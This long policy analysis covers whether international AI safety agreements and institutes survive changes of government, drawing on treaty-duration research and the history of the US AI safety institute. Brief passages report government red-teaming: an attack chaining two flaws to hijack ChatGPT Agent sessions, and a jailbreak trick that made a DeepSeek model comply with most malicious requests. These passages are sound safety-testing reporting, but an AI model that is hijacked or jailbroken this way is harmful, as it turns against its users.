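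Most organisations make a member wait six months to a year after it gives notice that it is leaving. This gives the other members time to negotiate, and sometimes a new government takes office before the wait ends. Trump gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, but Biden cancelled the exit before it took effect. In his second term, Trump gave notice early enough for the exit to go through.

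About half of the countries that leave an organisation later return to it. The eventual share may be higher, because the most recent leavers have had little time to return. Absences vary widely in length. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959 and returned in 1962, then left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. Iceland was out from 1992 to 2002. A ten-year absence may be tolerable for whaling, but it would be much more harmful for a body that tests AI models, because the models would have changed many times.

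The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, twice. President Reagan withdrew the country in the 1980s, and George W. Bush, also a Republican, brought it back in 2003. By then UNESCO had cut its budget and overhauled its hiring, and Bush wanted international support for the Iraq war and the campaign against terrorism. Trump's first administration left in 2018, citing bias against Israel among other complaints. Biden rejoined in 2023. UNESCO's management and finances had improved, and he did not want China to gain more influence over global standards while the United States was absent. In 2025 Trump's second administration announced a third exit, which takes effect on 31 December 2026.

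A change of government alone did not bring the United States back to UNESCO. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, spent eight years in office without rejoining, and the country returned only after UNESCO had reformed and a president had his own reasons to want a seat. Rivalry with China was one of the reasons for the later return in 2023. The same motive could bring a future American government back to a body that writes AI standards, even though the rivalry looks like an obstacle to cooperation on AI.

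The UNESCO case also shows why counting returns can be misleading. The United States returned after about twenty years the first time and about five the second, but its periods of membership also shortened, from fifteen years to less than four. A member that comes and goes this quickly is hard to rely on for any programme that takes years to build.

In January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum announcing American withdrawal from 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the list alarming and unprecedented in length, but point out that most of the bodies on it are not comparable to the organisations in their dataset, so the total cannot be compared directly with the worldwide rate of three or four withdrawals a year. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization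 and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. About half of the 66 are UN bodies, and many of the rest are forums, coalitions and funds. The list also includes the UN University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's analysis. The United States cannot leave it because it has no member states.

Trump did not announce an exit from the UN itself, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, or from the World Bank, where it holds the largest share of votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that he is leaving smaller bodies where the United States has less influence and whose work, such as development and environmental protection, does not match his priorities. They expect that some exits may never take effect and that a later administration may rejoin some of the bodies. This suggests that an AI organisation is more likely to keep the United States as a member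 if it gives the country real influence over decisions, though other members may object to that.

These numbers cover only organisations that rest on a treaty and have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The Bletchley Declaration, a memorandum between two safety institutes and the incident channel between the United States and China would not qualify. The American exits from the Paris accord and the Iran deal are missing for the same reason. Governments can drop a declaration without announcing it, so informal commitments probably lapse more often than governments formally leave organisations.

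### Punishing the leader and not the country

A country that wants to resume cooperation may find its former partners willing if it has a new leader. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005) models two governments that both gain from cooperating but are each tempted to take the benefits without doing their share. Each chooses how much to contribute and sees the other's contribution only imperfectly. If one catches the other's leader cheating, it refuses all further cooperation while that leader remains in office, but cooperation can restart under a new leader.

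This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who cheats. They compare what they would lose by replacing the leader, *C*, with the value of the cooperation they would lose if the leader stays, *V*, and they replace the leader if *C* is less than *V*. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 units a year and the leader would otherwise stay for four more years, so that *V* is 40. Voters who would lose 5 units by replacing the leader will do so, but people who would need an uprising and lose 100 will not. A leader who is easy to replace therefore has more to fear from being caught, so partners can trust that leader with a deeper agreement. In this model, frequent elections make a democracy's promises more credible, even though they seem to make it unreliable.

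Some evidence suggests that new leaders can repair relations that their predecessors could not. Good Authority's *Big elections are coming in 2019* summarises research that links leadership changes to the end of wars that earlier leaders found politically difficult to stop. However, the research also links these changes to more trade disputes and a greater likelihood of sanctions. UNESCO's readmission of the United States under new presidents is consistent with new leaders repairing relations, although UNESCO also had good reason to want American money.

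The model applies only partly to AI, because it depends on voters wanting the agreement and resenting a leader who breaks it. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order on AI, so his voters had little reason to punish him for doing so. The threat of removal is also weak for the two leaders who matter most, since the US constitution bars Trump from a third elected term and Xi does not face competitive elections. Partners may also struggle to detect and punish cheating, because a company or government can train a dangerous AI model without outsiders knowing.

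Partners also care about the next leader, not just the last one. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that withdrawal damages the country's reputation as well as that of the leader who ordered it. This matters because, as Mattes explains, governments accept the initial burdens of cooperation only if they expect the benefits to last. A partner might forgive the United States after an election and still doubt that the new policy will outlast the new president. It would then prefer agreements with immediate benefits, such as sharing a warning about a dangerous model, to ones that require it to rebuild its own regulation around American tests.

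### Is AI safety more like an alliance or like trade?

Leeds and Mattes chose their four areas because they differ in how sharply the issue divides society, how much control the leader has over it, and whether international law binds the country. All three also apply to AI. An alliance often needs the approval of a legislature and is binding under international law. A vote at the UN needs no such approval and is not binding, and few citizens notice it. Trade is highly visible and has clear winners and losers at home.

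Most AI safety cooperation resembles a UN vote in that the executive controls it and legal ties are weak. American presidents have made and unmade AI policy by executive order, and most international commitments on AI are nonbinding. But Leeds and Mattes found that democracies' UN votes were fairly stable when coalitions changed, so executive control and weak legal ties are not enough to make a policy volatile. This finding doesn't settle whether making AI agreements binding would protect them further, but how much an issue divides society seems to matter at least as much.

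How divisive an agreement is depends on what governments agree to do. A limit on releasing powerful models or selling advanced chips imposes large costs on companies that can lobby against it, as Mistral did in France. These agreements resemble trade agreements, and a new government with different backers may well reverse them. Shared methods for testing models, or a promise to report accidents, cost most companies little and attract less attention. They should be more stable, but they can still be disrupted. The Trump administration temporarily blocked foreign testers' access to advanced American models without any change of leader, so turnover does not explain it.

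AI cooperation does not yet have much of the institutional support that protects alliances. The Philippine alliance with the United States survived Duterte partly because many officials had built their work around it. The United States and China agreed on their AI incident channel only in September 2026, so few people in either government depend on it. If both countries trained staff to run the channel and wrote it into their emergency plans, a later president would find it harder to drop.

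The theory has a mixed record on AI so far. It fits South Korea, where a president from a rival party kept the AI law that his own party had supported. It fits Trump's break with Biden in January 2025 less well, because democracies are supposed to limit such swings in policy. But the order that Trump revoked was domestic policy that Congress had never passed, and his refusal to sign the Paris summit statement did not break an earlier promise. Neither action abandoned an agreement that Biden had made with another country, so they are weaker evidence about the durability of such agreements than they seem.

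Public attention to AI, already high in the November 2026 elections, could change this. As more groups expect to gain or lose from AI, even testing and incident reporting could become as contested as trade. But voters who worry about AI could punish a leader for abandoning a safety agreement, which is the condition McGillivray and Smith's model depends on.

### Polarisation may end the stability

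Mattes doubts that the pattern of the past century will continue. If voters divide into two hostile camps, there may be no centre to pull leaders toward moderate policies. Successive leaders may also have few supporters in common, since two leaders who each win 51% of the same electorate need to share only 2% of voters. Mattes worries most that politics will stop being about interests and become "about undoing what the other side has done". Democratic backsliding, in which leaders exclude voters and weaken courts and legislatures, would also leave fewer institutions able to stop a leader from breaking an agreement.

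In early 2022, Leeds said in Rice University's *New Rice book* that Brexit and Trump's foreign policy changes "may be exceptions", and left open whether polarisation would alter the pattern. The data she and Mattes used end in 2018, less than halfway through Trump's first term. Since then the United States has rejoined UNESCO and announced another exit, left the World Health Organization, and made plans to leave dozens of smaller bodies. These changes make it harder to call such upheavals exceptions, at least for the United States.

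The UNESCO record fits the worry about polarisation. One Republican president began the first American absence and another ended it, but from 2018 each exit and return followed the party in power. One case cannot prove a trend, and the presidents gave reasons other than party. But observers had come to expect reversal for its own sake. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, predicted in January that Trump would spend his first weeks on orders "aimed at visibly reversing Biden's policies", as he did with Biden's order on AI.

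Polarisation has affected some issues more than others. In 2023 Mattes expected considerable continuity in US policy on China whoever won the next election, because any president would face the same rival. That forecast has partly held. Both parties in Congress still favour tight controls on chip exports, although Trump has relaxed them in one case.

AI safety has not yet become a clear party issue in the United States either. Politicians in both parties have raised concerns about it, and Trump brought back a form of model review. If that remains true, the president who takes office in January 2029 will have less reason to cancel Trump's AI policies just because they are his. That president will still be able to end the model reviews without a vote in Congress.

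## Does a binding treaty last longer than an informal understanding?

Treaties approved by the US Senate last longer on average than agreements that presidents make by easier routes. Their legal form probably explains only part of the difference. A treaty needs wide support before it can pass, and governments intend many of the other agreements to end sooner. Legal form also gives little protection against a determined president, who can leave a treaty without asking the Senate.

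### How presidents make and end agreements

The United States has several ways to make a promise to another country, and they differ mainly in whose approval the president needs.

| Instrument | Who approves it | Binding under international law? | How a president usually ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Yes | Gives notice under the exit clause |
| Executive agreement with a later vote | Majorities in both chambers of Congress, after the talks | Yes | Gives notice, though Congress may have to repeal related laws |
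| Executive agreement under an existing law | Congress, in advance and in general terms | Yes | Gives notice or lets it expire |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | Gives notice or lets it expire |
| Nonbinding understanding | The president or a department | No | Stops following it |

Most executive agreements rest on a law that Congress passed earlier, sometimes by decades, to let presidents make agreements of a certain type, such as those on food aid. Congress has voted on only a few agreements after they were negotiated, including the North American Free Trade Agreement.

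The Constitution sets out how the United States joins a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan at the end of 1979 without a Senate vote, the Supreme Court declined to stop him. Congress can try to make withdrawal harder. A law passed in December 2023 bars presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though it is uncertain whether courts would enforce it.

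Presidents increasingly avoid binding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) collects more than 3,000 nonbinding American agreements, including joint statements by leaders and formal arrangements between government departments. It finds that they increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, and include some of the most important recent American commitments. Officials traditionally kept no central record of them and did not systematically report them to Congress or the public. Recent legislation has only partly fixed this.

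Almost all AI safety cooperation between governments is nonbinding, including the memoranda between safety institutes and the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the main exception. Poor records make nonbinding cooperation more likely to lapse by accident. A new minister may not know that a memorandum exists, and legislators who never saw it cannot object when officials stop following it.

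### Counting how long American agreements last

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long binding American agreements last. The study covered 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, about 5% of them Senate treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. About a fifth ended during the period, after 7.3 years on average.

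His method, survival analysis, comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how long patients live even though some are still alive when the study stops. An agreement still in force in 2012 is like one of those patients, because Nyarko knows only that it lasted at least that long. His main model is:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)*

Here *h(t)* is the risk that an agreement still in force will end in year *t* of its life, and *h₀(t)* is the baseline risk at that age. The term *x* stands for the agreement's characteristics, such as whether it is a treaty, and *β* measures how strongly they raise or lower the risk.

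Nyarko's preprint, an earlier draft of the article, gives a *β* of −1.315 for treaties among agreements that presidents signed when they had weak support in the Senate. This means a treaty had roughly 27% of the risk of ending that an otherwise similar executive agreement had (*e*^−1.315 ≈ 0.27). If 4% of those executive agreements ended in a given year, about 1% of the treaties would.

This gap could have arisen because treaties cover different subjects or involve more reliable partners. Nyarko therefore adjusted for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed, the strength of the president's party in the Senate, and whether different parties controlled Congress and the White House. Treaties still lasted longer. In his preprint, he estimates that a typical agreement from 1982 had a 0.15 chance of having ended by 2012 if it was a treaty, and a 0.5 chance if it was an executive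 agreement. In the published article, he compares treaties only with executive agreements that Congress authorised, and also finds that treaties are more durable.

Those two figures are for a "typical" agreement, in this case a defence agreement with Mexico under President Reagan. Presidents make only about 1% of defence agreements as treaties, so the 0.15 applies to an unusual document. It shows the size of the gap but is not a forecast for a treaty on AI.

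Nyarko suggests that treaties last because they are hard to pass. A president who intends to keep a promise will work to win two-thirds of the Senate, and one who does not will choose an easier route, so foreign governments can judge from the choice how serious the promise is. If this is right, treaties should outlast executive agreements by the widest margin when a president has little support in the Senate. A treaty's risk of ending is about 27% of an executive agreement's when support is weak, only slightly lower than the 31% when support is strong. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

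Senators often choose the form themselves, which is a problem for his explanation because a partner can learn little about a president's commitment from a form that senators imposed. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, found that American senators demanded the treaty form for two nuclear arms agreements with Moscow, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty of 1979 and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, though scholars cite both as cases where the foreign partner insisted on a treaty.

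Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, draws attention to Nyarko's finding that executive agreements which Congress approved after the negotiations may last about as long as treaties. Only a few such agreements exist, so the comparison is weak. But the vote itself may explain the similarity, since in both cases legislators voted on the actual text, which tested whether it had support outside the president's circle. An AI agreement might gain much of a treaty's durability from ordinary majorities in both chambers, which are easier to find than two-thirds of the Senate.

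### Agreements that are meant to end

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) argues that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long governments intended each agreement to last. She finds that most international agreements have an end date, and that many governments then replace them with new ones. Nyarko's method counts each of these planned endings as a failure.

The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on food aid between 1957 and 1967. Each covered different goods and quantities, because American surpluses and Taiwanese needs kept changing. Koremenos argues that we should measure the cooperation, which outlasted each of these short-lived agreements.

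Coffee is her main example. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas for each producing country to raise and steady the price, and importing countries enforced them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. A permanent agreement would have made this dispute impossible to settle, because the losing side would have been stuck with the result. With a fixed term, every country could accept the 1962 quotas for a few years and then bargain again. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

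The end date is probably also why the United States joined. It disliked cartels but feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours and push them toward the Soviet Union. It could accept a temporary exception to its free-market principles more easily than a permanent one.

Koremenos tested the argument more widely on 234 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004. Separate teams coded the problem each agreement dealt with and the terms it contained. Agreements were more likely to have an end date when governments faced high uncertainty about future shocks or about how the agreement would work in practice. Among the 76 agreements that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain subjects and to have end dates. On this view, presidents use executive agreements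 where short terms make sense, and the form itself does not make them end early.

Swaine adds that an agreement can leave the State Department's list because the other country withdrew, which has no bearing on American reliability. Agreements that nobody follows any more can also stay on the list for years.

These criticisms weaken Nyarko's conclusion but don't overturn it. He compared agreements within the same subject, which removes some of the difference in uncertainty. Koremenos's data include far fewer American agreements than his. She shows that form and end dates are correlated, but not that treaties and executive agreements with the same planned duration last equally long. Nobody has yet made that comparison using Nyarko's data.

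Her account of how the coffee agreements ended is also too favourable. She compares their end to a patient stopping treatment after recovering, because in her view coffee prices had steadied, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was won. But members suspended the quotas in July 1989, before the Cold War was over, because they could not agree on new ones, and the price then collapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also ended without a replacement when it expired in February 2026. An end date gives governments a chance to improve an agreement, but if relations are bad when that date arrives, the agreement can lapse without anyone deciding to break it.

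AI is uncertain in both of Koremenos's senses. Nobody knows which abilities the next models will have, and governments have little experience of what makes a test or limit work. Coffee negotiators could wait six to eight years between revisions, but an AI agreement that defines dangerous models by the computing power used to train them could be out of date within a year or two, as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. Her argument therefore supports short-term agreements more strongly for AI than for coffee.

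But frequent renewal adds risk. Suppose each renewal of an AI agreement has a 90% chance of succeeding. With two-year terms, the agreement needs four renewals to last a decade and has about a 66% chance of getting them all. With one-year terms, it needs nine, and the chance falls to about 39%.

Governments can reduce this risk by separating the parts of an agreement that go out of date quickly from the rest. A duty to test the most advanced models and warn other members of accidents could run for many years, while technical experts revise the tests and thresholds every few months. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works somewhat like this, since its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without each country ratifying the change. If members of an AI agreement failed to agree on a revision, an outdated threshold would stay in place, but the agreement would continue.

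### Four agreements that presidents abandoned

The United States has abandoned agreements of every form. Four well-known cases show what difference the form made, but they can't show how often each form fails, since all four were chosen because the agreement ended or the United States left it.

The Paris climate agreement is binding, and President Obama joined it in 2016 without a Senate vote. Members must report on their emissions, but each sets its own target and breaks no international law by missing it. Members could not give notice to leave during the first three years, and leaving took a year from the date of notice. Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again 107 days after it had left. Trump gave notice again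 in January 2025, and the country left a year later.

The United States may find it harder to rejoin the Paris agreement next time. Trump's January 2026 list of 66 bodies for the US to leave includes the UN climate convention, a treaty that the Senate approved in 1992. Only members of that convention can belong to the Paris agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

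**The Iran nuclear deal** of 2015 was nonbinding in the American government's view, but under it Iran gave up almost all of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Congress passed a law giving itself time to review the deal but did not block it. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Biden wanted to return, but talks failed in 2022. Iran had asked for a guarantee that the next president would not withdraw, which Biden could not give, and by then its engineers had learned to enrich uranium much faster.

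**The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. President George W. Bush, who wanted a national missile defence, gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2019 over the same complaint. He also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

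The record fits Nyarko's finding in one respect. Each arms treaty survived three changes of party in the White House and ended during the presidency that followed the fourth. The United States left the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal after the first change of party.

The arms treaties lasted because, for three decades, most American politicians wanted to keep them. The lopsided Senate votes reflected that support more than they created it. The treaties were not difficult to leave. Bush and Trump had to give only six months' notice, whereas the Paris agreement kept the United States in for nearly four years. Calling a divisive AI agreement a treaty would therefore not give it the same protection.

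Koremenos's argument fits the way the arms treaties ended. Both had unlimited terms, and both governments' circumstances changed more than the negotiators had expected. By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and by 2019 China had a large missile force that the INF Treaty did not cover. A fixed term might have prompted a renegotiation in time, although Russian cheating would have been a problem whatever the term.

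The ABM and INF treaties survived more changes of government than US membership of the Paris agreement did, but they would be harder to restore. The United States could rejoin Paris quickly because other members had kept the agreement going and Biden did not need the Senate's approval. The ABM and INF treaties each depended on two powers, so they ended when the United States withdrew. A president who wanted them back would have to negotiate new treaties with Russia and again win the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

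For AI, this favours agreements with many members over ones between only the United States and China, unless adding members would make agreement impossible. It also favours agreements that are easy to rejoin, though that may not be enough. The Iran deal had several members and was legally easy to rejoin, but Iran's demands had grown and its nuclear programme had advanced while the United States was outside the deal.

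### Deep agreements and lasting ones

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that an agreement can last a long time because it requires little. Other scholars had observed that governments obey most of the treaties they sign. Downs and his colleagues replied that many of these treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. They call an agreement deep when it makes governments act very differently from how they otherwise would. A deeper agreement usually gives each side more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement to survive.

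Koremenos makes a similar point by comparing two Senate treaties, the coffee agreement and the UN convention against racial discrimination. The convention has no end date and is still on the State Department's list, but it required little change from the United States. The coffee agreement ended long ago, but it required the United States to help police a cartel, despite the country's commitment to free markets.

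Even a treaty that requires little may fail in the Senate. Cohen notes that supporters promoted the UN convention on disability rights as a restatement of existing US law. In 2012 it fell five votes short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate. Cohen suggests that presidents may send the Senate agreements that matter less to them and keep urgent ones within their own authority. If so, treaties last a long time partly because some of them require little.

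The INF Treaty shows that a deep agreement can also last. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors into military bases for thirteen years. Inspection made cheating risky, and both governments wanted the missiles gone. Much of the benefit came early, and those missiles stayed destroyed after the treaty ended.

A limit on training advanced AI models would require as much change in behaviour as the INF Treaty did, but would lack some of its advantages. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. A developer that has stopped a training run still has its chips and staff, and could start again soon after the limit lapsed. The limit would need to last as long as the danger did, and negotiators could not expect that without first solving the inspection problem. An agreement to share test methods would require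 much less change, so it could last with little enforcement, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

### Should a government tie its successors' hands?

People elect a new government partly to change policy, and an agreement that is hard to leave can take some of that choice away from them for decades. This objection to binding agreements is particularly strong for AI, because the people writing rules in 2027 may badly misjudge the technology of 2032. It is stronger still when a president makes the commitment alone, or through an understanding that Congress never sees.

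One counterargument is that binding agreements rarely take away a new government's option to leave. According to Nyarko, Koremenos found exit clauses in about 70% of the agreements she sampled. A new government that uses one must give notice and explain its decision to partners, which slows its exit but doesn't prevent it. Fixed terms give governments even more choice, because whoever is in office at each renewal decides whether to continue.

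Later governments also benefit from being able to make lasting promises. If every American commitment expired with the president who made it, other countries would offer little in return, as Iran's demand for a guarantee showed. Later voters would then be free to choose, but their options would be worse.

Even when presidents act alone, their decisions seem to constrain any successor to some extent. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive action that lasts*, find that about 75% of all US executive orders have never been revoked, and that many of the effects of executive action cannot be undone. However, their figure covers domestic orders, many of them probably too minor to be worth revoking, and Biden's order on AI did not last.

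Inaction can bind later governments more tightly than a treaty. If a government allows a company to publish the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, no later government can recall them. A temporary limit with an exit clause would leave the next government more freedom. This argument applies only to harms that are both severe and hard to reverse. It does not justify locking in detailed rules about ordinary uses of AI, where a mistake in either direction is easier to correct.

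### One treaty or many small steps?

Some campaigners want a binding treaty that stops the most dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, published a draft agreement in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in capping the size of AI training runs and tracking the chips used for them. Supporters argue that voluntary measures cannot restrain a race, because each side will stop only if it trusts that the others have stopped too.

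Governments have mostly preferred small steps that are easy to make and change, such as joint statements, memoranda and the US–China incident channel. These can begin at once and need no vote in the US Senate. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore support from both parties, since neither holds that many seats. Small steps also let officials learn what works before they commit to it for years.

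The disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI will soon become. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years has little reason to value a slow series of modest agreements, however well they survive elections. But advocates of a treaty still have to explain how it would gain the kind of broad and lasting support that the ABM and INF treaties had, since making an agreement a treaty cannot create that support.

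The evidence on older agreements supports using small, renewable agreements for testing methods and incident warnings, which need frequent revision and place little burden on each country. It gives less support for using them to limit training. A country that gives up a lead in AI needs to believe that its rivals will remain bound for years, and a one-year understanding can't provide that assurance. A limit on training would probably need both strong inspection and a vote in each country's legislature.

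Small steps can build toward an agreement of that kind if they outlast the governments that took them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, because several governments were unwilling to commit permanently to something untried. Its members made it permanent in 1995.

Negotiators can also choose when a term ends. New START's first term was due to expire on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after Biden took office, and he and President Putin extended it with two days left. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might well have lapsed five years sooner. A renewable AI agreement would be safer if its terms ended in the middle of an American presidency, when officials have had time to learn what they would lose by letting it lapse.

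## What happened to AI safety institutes and technical standards when politics shifted?

The American and British governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, but both institutes were still testing advanced models in 2026. The British institute has kept more of its original purpose. The American institute has access to more companies' models than it had under Biden, but its international role has shrunk, and the National Security Agency (NSA) now decides which models fall under Trump's new review. The committees that write technical standards for AI have changed least, although American export rules disrupted similar committees for about a year.

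### A new name and mission in Washington

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week as the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out other leading developers.

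The US AI Safety Institute was in a weak position when Trump returned to office. No law had created it, and the new administration left it out of the Paris summit. In May 2025, Axios reported that officials planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). A draft press release gave it largely the same duties as before, including work with other countries.

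On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes a mission that differs in several ways from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's 2024 strategy.

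| | 2024 strategy | June 2025 mission |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Risks | Harm to public safety and individual rights as well as national security | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess rivals' systems, including possible backdoors |
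| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes with shared methods | Oppose burdensome foreign rules and ensure American dominance of AI standards |

Testing for three of the most serious kinds of misuse survived the change. Loss of control is not on the list of risks, although the words "such as" indicate that the list is not exhaustive. The international task changed most, from helping other governments build up their own testing under the old institute to protecting American companies from those governments' rules under the new one.

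The institute later received a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". A new name can therefore come with a very different mission or nearly the same one.

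### What the American institute did under its new name

The institute kept doing the kind of testing that the Biden administration had founded it to do. In September 2025, three months after Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, OpenAI described how CAISI had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's engineers found two security flaws and combined them into an attack that took over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

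On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

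The institute also expanded its links within government. In November 2024 it set up TRAINS, a task force on AI and national security, with experts from Commerce, the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and three other departments. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

But the institute's public work moved toward competition with China. Since the renaming, most of the evaluations NIST has announced by model name have been of Chinese systems, including several made by DeepSeek and Z.ai. Some tests directly concern safety. In September 2025 the institute reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Since anyone can download DeepSeek's models, that result is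 useful to every government. Other findings are closer to market research. The institute's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* concluded that the model was the most capable from a Chinese company at its release in November 2025.

The published results are therefore lopsided. Outsiders can read detailed criticism of Chinese models, but they can't tell what the institute found in most of the unreleased American models it tested, or whether the companies changed anything as a result. Under Biden, the institute did publish its findings on two American models. Secrecy doesn't prove that the testing is weak, since companies may be more willing to hand over models if the results stay private, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the institute still works.

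The institute's budget has stayed flat while its duties have grown. FedScoop reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That is a maximum, because Congress's instructions allow "up to" $10 million, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The White House proposed cuts at NIST for fiscal 2027, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). But Congress rarely passes a president's budget unchanged, and it gave NIST more in 2026 than Trump had requested.

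CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its funding. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was director for four days before the administration forced him out. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a public dispute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Burns had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. None of these changes followed an election, but they could still damage the institute's work, because few people with experience of building advanced models will give up a well-paid job for a post they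 could lose within days.

H.R. 9363, a bill in Congress from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would establish the institute in law and provide $20 million a year, although Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. If the bill passed, a later Commerce secretary could still change the institute's priorities but could not abolish it without Congress.

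### Did Claude Mythos bring government testing back?

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it feared that attackers would exploit the model's hacking skills. *From Mocking Safety Tests to Rebuilding Them*, Developments Today's summary of reporting by Ars Technica, presents this as the moment the Trump administration turned back to safety testing. On 4 May news outlets reported that the White House was considering mandatory reviews of new models and that Mythos was the reason. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed the next day.

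This account is partly right. Testing had never stopped, as the work with OpenAI in 2025 shows, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already assigned the institute to lead national security evaluations. The institute probably also began negotiating with the three companies before the reports about compulsory reviews appeared. Mythos seems to have turned a small, little-noticed programme into a White House priority, and it drew in agencies with far more power than NIST.

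Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divides the work of assessing AI models among several officials. Officials first develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, which conducts electronic spying and protects government secrets, then decides whether a model's abilities are advanced enough for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The voluntary review lasts up to 30 days and takes place before the company shares the model with other trusted partners, such as power grid operators, which the government helps to choose. NIST's director is only one of several officials consulted on the design.

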